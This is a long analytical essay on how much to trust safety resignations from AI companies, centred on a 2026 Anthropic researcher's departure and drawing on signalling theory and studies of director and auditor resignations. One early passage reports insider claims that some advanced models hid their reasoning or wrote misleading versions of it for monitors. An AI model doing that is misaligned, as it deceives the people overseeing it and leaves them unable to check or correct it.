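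Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, also signed. When Coxon resigned, Marks wrote in a personal capacity that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that researchers had no method that could reliably align AI. He said he stayed because he hoped his research would make human extinction less likely. His post supported much of what Coxon had said about the danger, and he had no resignation to justify, so anyone who treats only departures as warnings would miss evidence like his.

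In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff had also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use.

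The sources also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said their leaders were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

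These accounts reveal more about the models than Coxon's resignation did, but outsiders cannot check who the sources were, how much each knew, or how many came from each company. They are a reason to worry more about both developers, but do not help much in deciding which is worse. They also show that worried people stay at OpenAI even though they could apply to Anthropic. If these employees think nobody can yet control the strongest models, moving there would not solve the problem.

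### Should worried staff stay?

Many people who fear AI think worried employees should keep their jobs. A safety researcher who leaves can no longer find faults in models that the company will build anyway, and the replacement may care less. Insiders can take part in decisions, study unreleased models and warn the public later if things get worse. Some people have left jobs outside the industry to work inside it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a grant-maker, where he had led a team studying the danger from AI, to help design Claude's character.

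This argument is strongest at companies with few safety staff, where each person makes more difference. Anthropic has many safety staff, so colleagues could probably continue the work of a safety researcher who left. That makes leaving easier to justify, which partly offsets the lack of a safer company to join.

One reply is that the argument can justify staying through almost anything. Hirschman saw this among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. The worse the policy became, the more important they felt it was to stay and prevent something worse. He also pointed out that people cannot fully escape an organisation whose actions affect everyone. Someone who leaves an AI company still has to live with the AI it builds. Hirschman thought that in such cases it could be better to resign in protest and fight the organisation from outside.

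The argument for staying is also a smaller version of Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier. Anthropic says that less careful developers would lead if it stayed away, much as an employee says that a less careful colleague would take their job. Someone who has stopped believing the company's argument will probably start to doubt their own reason for staying.

Most researchers know these arguments, so those who leave over safety have probably considered the case for staying and rejected it. How much their departure tells outsiders depends on the work they did. Coxon worked on pretraining and would have added to what he saw as the danger by staying, so he had less reason to stay than a safety researcher would. Before leaving, a safety researcher would have to conclude that the work was not helping or that the company was not taking it seriously, as Leike had suggested of OpenAI. If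 someone in a position like Leike's resigned from Anthropic with a similar complaint, outsiders would have good reason to take it more seriously than Coxon's departure, because that person would be giving up useful work and would have no safer frontier company where they could continue it.

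## Do money forgone and suspicion of marketing change how far a warning is believed?

A researcher who resigns usually gives up money. Outsiders consider this loss because they suspect some warnings about AI are advertising. When Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) noted that sceptics see the companies' talk of a threat to humanity as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful.

Suspicion of marketing hurts the credibility of someone leaving Anthropic more than that of someone leaving a company with a commercial reputation. Anthropic already tells the public that AI could be catastrophic, so a departing employee who says AI may kill everyone can sound like a company spokesman. The warning also makes the product sound impressive, because only an extremely capable system could kill everyone. The same warning from a departing OpenAI employee fits that company's image less well and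 is harder to dismiss. The difference is modest, though, since Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders have given similar warnings.

### The case for treating the warnings as advertising

In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accused the industry of "doom trolling". He compared an Anthropic report on AI that improves itself to Ford warning that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and use everything they have to stop the others, and that otherwise they are profiting from the anxiety of millions of people.

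Altman had made a similar charge in April about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quoted him comparing the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and four months later OpenAI itself slowed the release of Astra because of its hacking ability.

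David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in 2025. 404 Media wrote that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree that such warnings are self-serving, and some would add that established companies use them to influence regulation. But it found the argument less compelling from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had their own way to influence the rules.

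The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, made the charge against Coxon himself, calling his announcement an "op". It argued that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and so had a reason to want regulation that would slow its competitors. It also noted that staff of three campaign groups were among the first to repost him, and that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had given money to all three groups or their affiliates. But Tallinn was funding work on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed. The reposts are evidence that campaigners helped spread the message, as they normally do, but they do not show that Anthropic arranged anything.

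A more serious version of the objection could be true even if Coxon is sincere. A company that hires frightened people and tells them their work may decide the future of humanity will have employees who quit and sincerely describe its technology as almost unimaginably powerful. The company can benefit from their warnings without planning them. The shares Coxon lost are evidence about his motives, so they don't answer this version of the objection, which doesn't depend on why he spoke out.

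### How much of a warning could be advertising?

Marketing could explain Coxon's claim that AI might kill everyone. But it is much harder to see what the company gained from an employee who called it irresponsible weeks before it filed to sell shares and who suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. Leike's complaint about computing power and Hitzig's about advertisements fit the marketing explanation even worse, because neither made OpenAI's models sound impressive. So a warning's content is a better guide to how much to discount it than the company's name is.

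Anthropic's record on regulation does not fit very well with the cynical reply that a ban would suit any company that had fallen behind. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to narrow a safety bill so that the state could sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. A company that wanted the strictest possible rules for everyone would not have done that, though it might still want milder rules that start-ups would struggle to afford.

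Newport's dilemma also counts more against the company than against the person who leaves it. He said that anyone who believed the warnings should stop building the technology and try to stop others, which is roughly what Coxon did. The argument applies more to the people who agreed with Coxon and stayed, and they shocked Newport most in September. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport gave a different account of why the companies carry on. He estimated that they could stop developing their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on expected revenue, and guessed that they continued because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. If he was right, the warnings are mostly sincere and a desire for sales explains little of them.

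One reader commented under the June essay that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s had hidden the danger of their products, which is the more usual way for a business to protect its profits. Another replied that AI companies could be publicizing danger for the same purpose, to raise their share price and attract investors. Both are possible, so the motive has to be judged from something other than the warning, such as what the speaker was willing to lose.

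### Why a sacrifice can be convincing

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a costly act can reveal what words cannot. In his example, employers cannot tell productive applicants, who are worth 2 to them, from unproductive ones, who are worth 1. Studying is harder for unproductive workers, so reaching education level *y* costs an unproductive worker *y* and a productive one *y*/2.

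Suppose employers pay 2 to workers who reach a required level of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement earns a worker 1 more. If the required level is 1.5, reaching it costs an unproductive worker 1.5, which is more than the gain, and a productive worker 0.75, which is less. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups in this way, so education can signal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful.

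A resignation works a little differently, because a sincere person and a pretender lose the same pay. What differs is the benefit. Let *c* be the cost of resigning and *g* the fame or other reward that either person could expect. The sincere person also gains *v*, the relief of no longer helping to build something they think is dangerous. The resignation separates them when

*g < c < g + v*

Giving up money makes a warning more believable when a sincere person would accept the loss but a pretender would not. The size of the sacrifice means little by itself, because the person may expect to gain more by leaving. Someone who gives up $1 million but expects to earn $2 million from a book about resigning could come out ahead without believing the warning.

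### What Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up

| | Coxon, 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Anthropic shares he had not yet earned | OpenAI shares he had already earned |
| Value | Not public | About $1.7 million |
| What would have secured them | Two more months of work | Signing a promise not to criticise OpenAI |
| What happened to them | He lost them | He kept them after OpenAI changed its terms |

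Coxon told Axios that Anthropic staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares. He left after four months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought this protected him from the accusation that he stood to make millions from the share sale while telling others to stop.

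Coxon had not yet earned the shares he lost by resigning, so the headline's phrase "gave up his equity" wrongly implies that he owned them. Anyone who leaves such a job loses unearned shares. His timing is better evidence of his motives, because someone who only wanted publicity could have waited until November, collected the first shares and then denounced the company. Coxon either could not bear to continue or thought the summer's break-ins had made September the right moment to speak. Both explanations suggest that he cared about the message. But nobody outside the company knows how much money was involved, and he had spent only a few months in the job.

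He also still held shares in OpenAI, which The Daily Wire treated as a possible motive for exaggerating the power of AI. The shares are a real conflict of interest, but it is unclear whether they would push him to exaggerate that power or play it down. He could gain if frightening people raises the value of AI companies, but his shares would probably fall if his warning led to a ban on better models. He also criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, in which he had no stake, and this makes it less likely that he was trying to promote OpenAI.

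Kokotajlo's sacrifice is more convincing. The New York Times valued his shares at about $1.7 million, and he wrote on LessWrong that they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He could have kept them by signing OpenAI's exit agreement and not criticizing the company. Someone faking concern would have signed, and so would many sincere people with a family to support.

OpenAI later dropped the threat, so he lost nothing. That does not weaken the signal, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision. For the same reason, an unexpected loss after someone leaves is not evidence of what they believed when they resigned.

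Leike's warning has to be judged mostly without evidence that he gave up money. He moved to a competitor that could pay him well and that benefited when people thought badly of OpenAI. But outsiders could check his complaint about computing power, so its credibility did not depend on a financial sacrifice.

### Sincere people can be wrong

A sacrifice is evidence that someone believes what they are saying, but it doesn't show that they are right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. They were clearly sincere, but their prediction was wrong.

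Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took this view of Coxon. He thought Coxon was acting in good faith and a substantial group of frontier lab employees held similar views. But he thought many of them, especially at Anthropic, were out of touch and worked with "a religious energy" that distorted their forecasts. They had bet early on rapid progress in AI and had repeatedly been right, which does not guarantee that they are right about what comes next. Lambert expected human limits on building models and allocating resources to slow AI that improves itself. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he took attacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously.

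Lambert's description of the atmosphere at the companies comes from his own conversations and those of friends, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It would also be a mistake to reject a forecast just because the people making it are intense. But his argument implies a limit on how much a sacrifice can add to a warning's credibility. Suppose sincere employees are twice as likely to condemn a company that behaves badly as one that behaves well, and an observer initially puts the chance of bad conduct at 20%. A condemnation from an employee known to be sincere would raise that to 33%, and a larger sacrifice could not raise it further.

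Sincerity matters more when leavers report what they have seen and heard than when they make predictions. Coxon could hardly be mistaken about whether senior colleagues had told him of fears they toned down for the press, so the main doubt is whether he was telling the truth, and the shares he lost are some evidence that he was. They are much weaker support for his prediction that AI could soon acquire real power, because an honest person can easily be wrong about the future.

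### Fame, jobs and influence

Someone who resigns can gain publicity and career options as well as money. Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after he resigned, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, and he had given the Wall Street Journal the story before posting it himself. In Gizmodo's view, he certainly had more choices than a week earlier. He said he might write independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency body. Those jobs would probably pay much less than training frontier models, so they are a poor explanation for his resignation. No published report seems to mention a book deal.

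He has also gained some political influence. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify to the city council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, as members considered a package of AI bills. But his influence does not help much in judging whether he is sincere, because someone who feared a catastrophe would want influence at least as much as someone pretending to.

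Some critics suspected that professionals had organised the attention. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with any third party. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that his interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates. If the firm was involved before he resigned, his denial was misleading and observers should trust his word somewhat less. If he hired help only after his posts spread, the report does not contradict his denial. Lambert guessed that Coxon had told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to share his posts, which he called normal practice. He saw this as "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a plot to capture regulators.

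The reward in the inequality is the one a person could expect before resigning. Lambert thought nobody involved had known how far the posts would spread, and Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that earlier resignations had reached far fewer people. Coxon therefore had little reason to expect fame on this scale. The next person to resign from a frontier company will have seen what happened to him, so their expected reward will be higher and the same sacrifice will be less convincing.

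The other leavers don't fit a single pattern. Kokotajlo became well known, but he could not have counted on that when he put most of his savings at risk. Hitzig announced her departure in one of the world's most prominent newspapers and made a specific argument that readers could assess without trusting her. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Sharma planned to become "invisible", which makes it unlikely that fame was the goal.

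### What leavers were free to say

Sharma's letter might be vague because he had no specific complaint, or because he had one and could not voice it. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the company allowed its former staff to say.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, or being unable to sell them. Vox made the terms public that month. Altman said the company had never taken back such shares, but employees could not be sure that it never would, and the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the agreement.

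Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, which offer departing staff money in return for accepting certain terms. It did not address this until July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said publicly that he knew of such agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing the clauses. He said the company would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns, and that people were free to say they had signed.

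McCandlish also said some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. So a safety-branded company had silenced some of its former staff and then understated how restrictive the agreements were. OpenAI's practice was still worse, because it applied to departing staff in general and threatened pay they had already earned.

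An invented example shows how such agreements change what we can infer from someone's silence. Suppose 30% of the people who leave a company have seen serious misconduct there. Of those witnesses, 80% describe it if they are free to speak, but only 10% do if they have signed an agreement. Suppose also that nobody invents a complaint.

| What outsiders know about the leaver | Chance that a leaver who describes no misconduct saw some |
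|---|---|
| Free to speak | 8% |
| Bound by an agreement | 28% |
| Equally likely to be free or bound | 19% |

The lack of a specific complaint is quite reassuring when a leaver is free to speak, since it cuts the chance that something is wrong from 30% to 8%. It means almost nothing if an agreement restricts what they can say. Secret agreements also damage the credibility of people who never signed one, because outsiders cannot tell who has signed.

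Sutskever's warm farewell to OpenAI deserves little weight as praise, because it came about a week before the company withdrew its terms and outsiders do not know what he had signed. The small number of public complaints about Anthropic before mid-2024 is also somewhat less reassuring than it looks. Sharma left long after both companies had changed their rules, so his vagueness was more likely his own choice. Coxon plainly did not feel bound to be polite about Anthropic, so his later remark that he had not seen it cut corners is more informative than the same remark from someone with severance pay to protect.

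The companies' formal rules are now better. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself. OpenAI's published policy lets staff report concerns through an anonymous hotline or to government agencies. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or inside the company. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

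Confidentiality agreements still apply, so a former employee may be free to call a company reckless but not to publish the internal email that would prove it. Forlini criticised Coxon for offering no screenshots, emails or specific examples, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". They were right that a warning without details is hard for regulators to act on. But publishing internal documents would have been a serious legal risk for Coxon, while giving his opinion was fairly safe. Outsiders should therefore expect even a well-founded complaint to arrive without documents, and give more weight to whether the person leaving can describe what went wrong.

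## In other industries, does a good reputation soften or sharpen bad news?

AI companies have had too few safety resignations to show whether a good reputation changes how people react to bad news about a company. Research on carmakers and publicly traded companies, which provide many more cases, has found two opposite effects. One is an expectation penalty, where a good reputation makes the damage worse because people expected more. The other is an insurance effect, where a good reputation limits the damage because people are more willing to treat the problem as bad luck or a rare lapse.

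Both effects concern how strongly people react, and people can react strongly to news that means little. Research on director and auditor resignations is useful because it also covers what happened to the companies afterwards.

### Car recalls

Recalls allow a fairly good comparison because admired and ordinary carmakers both have them. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) used American recalls from 1975 to 1999 to test whether a good reputation softens or sharpens the market's reaction. They found an expectation penalty, meaning that highly reputed carmakers suffered more in the market after a recall. The penalty was milder for carmakers with few equally reputed rivals and for those that specialized in a narrow range of products.

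Anthropic also has few rivals with an equally good reputation for safety. A disappointed customer who chose it for safety has no frontier company with a clearly better record to switch to. They may think much worse of Anthropic but keep paying, so its sales could fall less than its reputation.

Toyota's recalls, which began in November 2009, fit the expectation penalty less well. Toyota had an excellent reputation for quality, and the recalls received heavy coverage. The economist Robert Hammond compared the resale prices of affected cars with those of similar models from other makers, such as Honda. According to NC State University (2012), the affected cars lost only about 2% of their value, which was within the study's margin of error, and the effect did not last beyond December.

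Hammond also looked at Audi's 1980s recalls of cars that accelerated without warning. He concluded that it mattered more how well established a company's reputation was than whether it was a reputation for high quality. If so, Anthropic, founded in 2021, has less protection than an older company with an equally good name. Rhee and Valdez argued almost the reverse in *Contextual Factors Surrounding Reputation Damage with Potential Implications for Reputation Repair*. They wrote that established companies face heavier expectations, so the media react strongly when one does something unexpected.

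Twenty-five years of recalls are better evidence of what usually happens than Rhee and Valdez's theory or Hammond's price data, which come mainly from one episode. The expectation penalty is therefore probably real in this industry, but a company with a long-established reputation may escape it.

A company can also have more than one reputation. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* (Majid and Rhee, 2018) found that a product's reputation can have a different effect from its maker's. Programmers' admiration for Claude is similarly separate from Anthropic's reputation for caution, and may do little to protect the company from a complaint about safety.

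### Why people dislike hypocrites

In experiments, people condemn the same misdeed more harshly when it contradicts values the wrongdoer has endorsed. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the main reason is deception. A cheater who condemns cheating implies that they don't cheat, and so gets credit they haven't earned. Other possible reasons are that people dislike inconsistency, or think the wrongdoer is weak-willed or knew better.

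One of their online experiments gave 619 participants four scenarios each, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Across the experiments, participants took condemnation of bad behaviour as a sign that the speaker behaved well, and found it more convincing than a direct claim of good behaviour. They also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct, but largely forgave hypocrites who admitted doing what they condemned. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants saw these "honest hypocrites" as no worse than people who did the same thing without condemning anyone.

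Anthropic resembles an honest hypocrite in one respect. It warns that frontier AI is dangerous while building it, but it has openly acknowledged since 2023 that its products could add to the race. If deception is what people mind, a resignation that only points out this tension should not make them much angrier. They would have better reason to feel deceived if a former employee showed that Anthropic had secretly skipped safety tests while advertising its caution, but Coxon did not accuse it of that.

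However, people may judge companies by a stricter standard. In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs found that a firm can seem hypocritical by deceiving people or merely by behaving inconsistently. Being open about a contradiction may therefore not excuse it.

In an earlier marketing experiment, a firm seemed more hypocritical when it announced its principles and then broke them than when the bad conduct came first. A safety-branded lab is always in the worse position, because it states its principles when it is founded and any lapse comes later. More recent research on conflicting reports about firms' social responsibility found that more credible firms were more likely to suffer.

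### Reputation as insurance

A share price falls after bad news partly because investors have to guess whether the company is badly run or unlucky. A record of good works may persuade them that it was unlucky. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) tested this idea on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. It found that activities aimed at society at large gave shareholders an "insurance-like" benefit, but good treatment of trading partners, such as customers and suppliers, did not.

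A likely explanation is that treating customers well is good business, so it reveals little about a company's character. Anthropic's safety work includes both kinds. A reliable model is easier to sell, and people who think the company's warnings are marketing will see most of its caution as good business too. Giving up a Pentagon contract is much harder to explain that way, so it should protect the company more when bad news comes.

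Flammer (2012) found something similar for the environment by measuring how share prices moved on news that a company had harmed or helped it. Companies with strong environmental records lost less after harmful events and gained less after good ones. One would expect this if investors had already formed a view of these companies that a single event did little to change. The protection may have weakened, though. In the published version of the research, which covers events up to 2009, Flammer (2013) reported that investors had come to punish environmental harm more as public pressure on companies increased.

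### Does it matter what the company boasted about?

Both effects appeared in a single scandal in the 2000s, when many American companies turned out to have backdated stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day the company grants it. Some companies falsely recorded an earlier date, when the price had been lower, which made the options more valuable. Janney and Gove (2011) studied how investors reacted as companies' involvement became public. A general reputation for social responsibility partly protected a company's share price, but a reputation for good corporate governance made the reaction worse, because backdating was a failure of governance.

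Similarly, Wernicke proposed in *CEO hypocrisy* that the public is more likely to condemn an executive for excessive pay if the firm seems to be "doing good" in the same moral area. By this reasoning, a safety complaint should hurt Anthropic more than a complaint about how it treats its office cleaners, and its refusal to allow mass surveillance should protect it only from complaints about matters other than surveillance.

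Flammer's results do not fit this rule, because a good environmental record softened the reaction to environmental harm, even though both are in the same area. One possible reason is that a good record makes an accident easier to excuse but makes a deliberate breach look like a betrayal. Many environmental harms are accidents, whereas backdating stock options is deliberate.

*Well Known or Well Liked?* mentions two companies with good reputations that fared differently after bad news. Tesla's shares fell by about 30% after a video showed one of its cars on fire, then reached new highs within months. Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests while advertising them as clean, and the damage was severe.

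Under Bayes' rule, a good reputation can either soften or sharpen bad news, even if nobody feels betrayed. In this invented example, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a trusted company is reckless and a 50% chance that an ordinary one is. A security failure is twice as likely at a reckless company as at a careful one, since careful companies have accidents too. A deliberately broken promise is 20 times as likely at a reckless company.

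| Belief that the company is reckless | Trusted company | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10% | 50% |
| After a security failure (likelihood ratio 2) | 18% | 67% |
| After a deliberately broken promise (likelihood ratio 20) | 69% | 95% |

The security failure raises the observer's suspicion of the trusted company by 8 percentage points and of the ordinary one by 17, so reputation works as insurance. The broken promise raises suspicion of the trusted company by 59 points and of the ordinary one by 45, so the trusted company suffers an expectation penalty. With these starting beliefs, a good reputation softens the effect of evidence with a likelihood ratio below 9 and sharpens the effect of stronger evidence.

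Research on the press has found a similar pattern. The Strategic Management Society's *A firm's celebrity or reputation can guide how it responds to media* describes a study that found highly reputed firms were more likely to face a media scandal when their misconduct was objectively severe. So the strength of the evidence in a resignation matters, and studies of directors give some idea of how strong that evidence usually is.

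### When directors leave unexpectedly

Independent directors are board members who oversee a company's managers but do not work for the company. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, recorded 7,154 departures among such directors at 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010. Most were routine, and retirement was the most common cause.

To find the others, the researchers built a statistical model to predict who would leave, based on facts such as a director's age, other jobs and attendance, and the company's recent performance. They called a departure a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying another year. About 30% of departures were surprises by this definition.

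Departures as a whole did not predict bad events over the next 12 months, but surprise departures did.

| Event in the next 12 months | Average chance | Increase after a surprise departure | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company corrects accounts after suspected deliberate misstatement | 1.6% | 0.4 points | 1.2 |
| Shareholders sue for fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points | 1.2 |
| Share price falls extremely sharply in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 points | 1.1 |
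| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 18.8% | 3.1 points | 1.2 |

The last column is a rough conversion of the paper's results, based on about 13% of companies having a surprise departure in a given year. Surprise departures are weak warnings, so someone who put the chance of a bad event at 18.8% should raise it only to about 21.5%. At a ratio of 1.2, a good reputation should also soften the news. In the invented example above, the observer's suspicion would rise by about 2 points for the trusted company and 5 for the ordinary one.

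Losing a good director might have caused the companies' trouble. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 124 directors who died in office, since a death removes a director without revealing anything about the company's future. Profits did not fall after these deaths, and lawsuits and corrected accounts did not become more common. The result was less clear for extreme falls in the share price, and a sample of 124 deaths could miss a moderate effect. Still, it is more likely that the directors who left saw trouble coming and wanted to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work.

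Investors evidently noticed only part of this at first. The researchers found 361 departures with no other company news around the same time, and share prices fell by 0.4% to 0.7% around the surprise ones. Over the following year, companies with surprise departures also did worse, by roughly 0.3% to 0.4% a month, than companies where no independent director had left. The director cited a disagreement with management in only two of the surprise departures in this group.

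### When directors say why they are leaving

Public criticism makes a departure more informative. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) studied 52 announcements of outside directors' resignations between 1990 and 2003. In half, the directors said they were too busy or gave other personal reasons. The paper classed the other half as conflicts, mostly because the directors criticized management or gave no reason.

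Over three days, share prices fell an average of 3.1% after the conflict resignations and did not change significantly after the others. Seven companies left the stock market within months, all after conflict resignations. If the two kinds of resignation were equally informative, that would happen by chance about once in 200 times. Two of the seven went bankrupt, although another two left because they were bought by other companies.

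The critics were well placed to know about problems, since they were more likely than other departing directors to work in finance and to sit on the committees that oversee accounts and executive pay. Their companies had falling profits and signs that managers were inflating earnings. Leike was similarly well placed at OpenAI, but Coxon was more like a director who had never sat on the audit committee.

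Dewally and Peck also found that, in the six months after a public protest, share prices in the conflict group beat the market and the companies were more likely to change their senior managers. The protests may have forced boards to act, but prices also tend to recover after a bad spell, and the directors who left may have been blocking the changes. If protests do lead to reform, some companies will stay out of trouble because somebody resigned, and those warnings will look mistaken to anyone who judges them by counting later disasters.

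### When auditors resign

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts. An auditor's resignation can be routine, since auditors drop clients that no longer suit them. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* examined 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. About a quarter came with news of a disagreement over the accounts or the company's financial controls, and share prices fell after those. The rest came without an explanation, and prices did not react.

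Other findings differ on how much auditor resignations move prices. *Auditor resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that investors reacted negatively and that the size of the price drop varied with legal risk. *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (Choi, Mande and Son, 2019) noted that earlier studies of auditor changes had produced mixed results, and suggested that many had looked at too few days. In its data, prices began to fall 60 days before an auditor's resignation and kept falling for at least 30 days afterward. Some investors may have known about the company's problems before the auditor left.

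A resignation may still be meaningful when investors react weakly. *Auditor resignation and risk factors* reports that, in the three years after an auditor resigned, companies were more likely to be sued by shareholders, have problems with their financial controls and be delisted from a national stock exchange. So auditors, like directors, often knew something that outsiders learned later.

### Did anyone compare admired companies with others?

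These studies of directors and auditors show that some resignations precede trouble, but none sorted companies by reputation, so they don't show whether a resignation predicts trouble better or worse when it comes from an admired company. Research on reputation shows how harshly people punish admired companies for bad news, but not how well the news predicted what happened next.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues come closest to comparing companies by reputation. They used a company's size and age partly as measures of the prestige of a seat on its board, and found that share prices fell further after directors unexpectedly left smaller companies. If size is a fair measure of prestige, investors reacted less to departures from prestigious companies, which suggests that a good reputation softens bad news. This is only weak evidence, because outsiders also know less about small companies and so learn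 more from any news about them.

*Auditor Resignation and Firm Ownership Structure* compared auditor resignations at family firms and other firms between 2004 and 2008. Auditors were less likely to resign from family firms, but more likely to do so when a descendant of the founder was in charge. This suggests that the usual rate of departures can differ even between companies of the same kind, though family ownership is very different from a reputation for safety.

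### How much of this applies to AI researchers?

The clearest lesson is that explanations matter. Share prices fell more when departing directors or auditors described a conflict. Explanations should matter at AI companies too, because their value does not depend on company law or share prices.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI labs. A director sees the accounts of the whole company and has legal duties to it. Court decisions in Delaware have made some directors afraid that resigning in protest could breach those duties. Directors therefore have a strong reason to leave quietly, which makes a public protest more informative. AI researchers do not have a director's duties, and they usually see a smaller part of the company, though they may understand that part better than any director would.

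A listed company's share price also gives researchers a daily record of what investors think, but Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when Coxon resigned. Even if they had been, the price would have reflected expected profits more than danger. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no shares, and investors might welcome a company's decision to move faster.

The biggest obstacle to comparing AI with other industries is that many AI warnings concern the future. Misstated accounts often come to light within a few years, so researchers can check whether the people who left were right. But someone who correctly warned of a 10% chance of catastrophe would still look wrong nine times out of ten. Outsiders can check smaller claims sooner, such as whether a company gave a safety team the computing power it had promised or kept its models inside a test environment. Evidence from directors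 and auditors is therefore a better guide to complaints like Leike's about a company's conduct than to complaints like Coxon's about where the race will lead.

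## Did observers react more strongly to the Anthropic departures, and was its reputation the reason?

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention than any earlier safety resignation. But Sharma had left the company seven months before, and his post on X got fewer views than Leike's had when he left OpenAI. The view counts for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and those for Coxon come from Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Forlini and paddo.

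| Departure | Company | Views of the post on X | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million | Total reported in September 2026 |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million | First 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 115 million | About one day |
| | | Over 150 million | Just under two days |
| | | 169 million | Just under five days |

The fairest comparison is between Coxon's and Sharma's posts, because their view counts cover almost the same length of time. Both men were leaving Anthropic, but Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views. If Anthropic's reputation for safety explained the attention, Sharma's post should have had at least as many views as Coxon's. Sharma led a safety team, had been there for over two years, and left in the same month that Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause.

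Views also exaggerate the difference. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, or one for every 200 views. Coxon's had 164,000 reposts after five days, or about one for every 1,000 views. By reposts, Coxon's lead is still about 33 to one.

### How reporters and critics read the departures

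Some reporters did link their surprise to Anthropic's reputation. Axios wrote that the company's cautious image made Coxon's departure "particularly striking". The Philadelphia Inquirer took the same view, adding that Amodei had stood apart from the rest of the industry by calling for the government to vet the most advanced systems before release.

Many of their readers had no such image of the company. In March 2026, fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic. A February poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found that 56% of American adults had heard little or nothing about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, probably the best-known example of the company acting on its principles. Some people must have learned from the same article that Anthropic was supposed to be the careful company and that a researcher had quit. Reputation can therefore make a story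 more dramatic even for readers who had expected nothing of the company.

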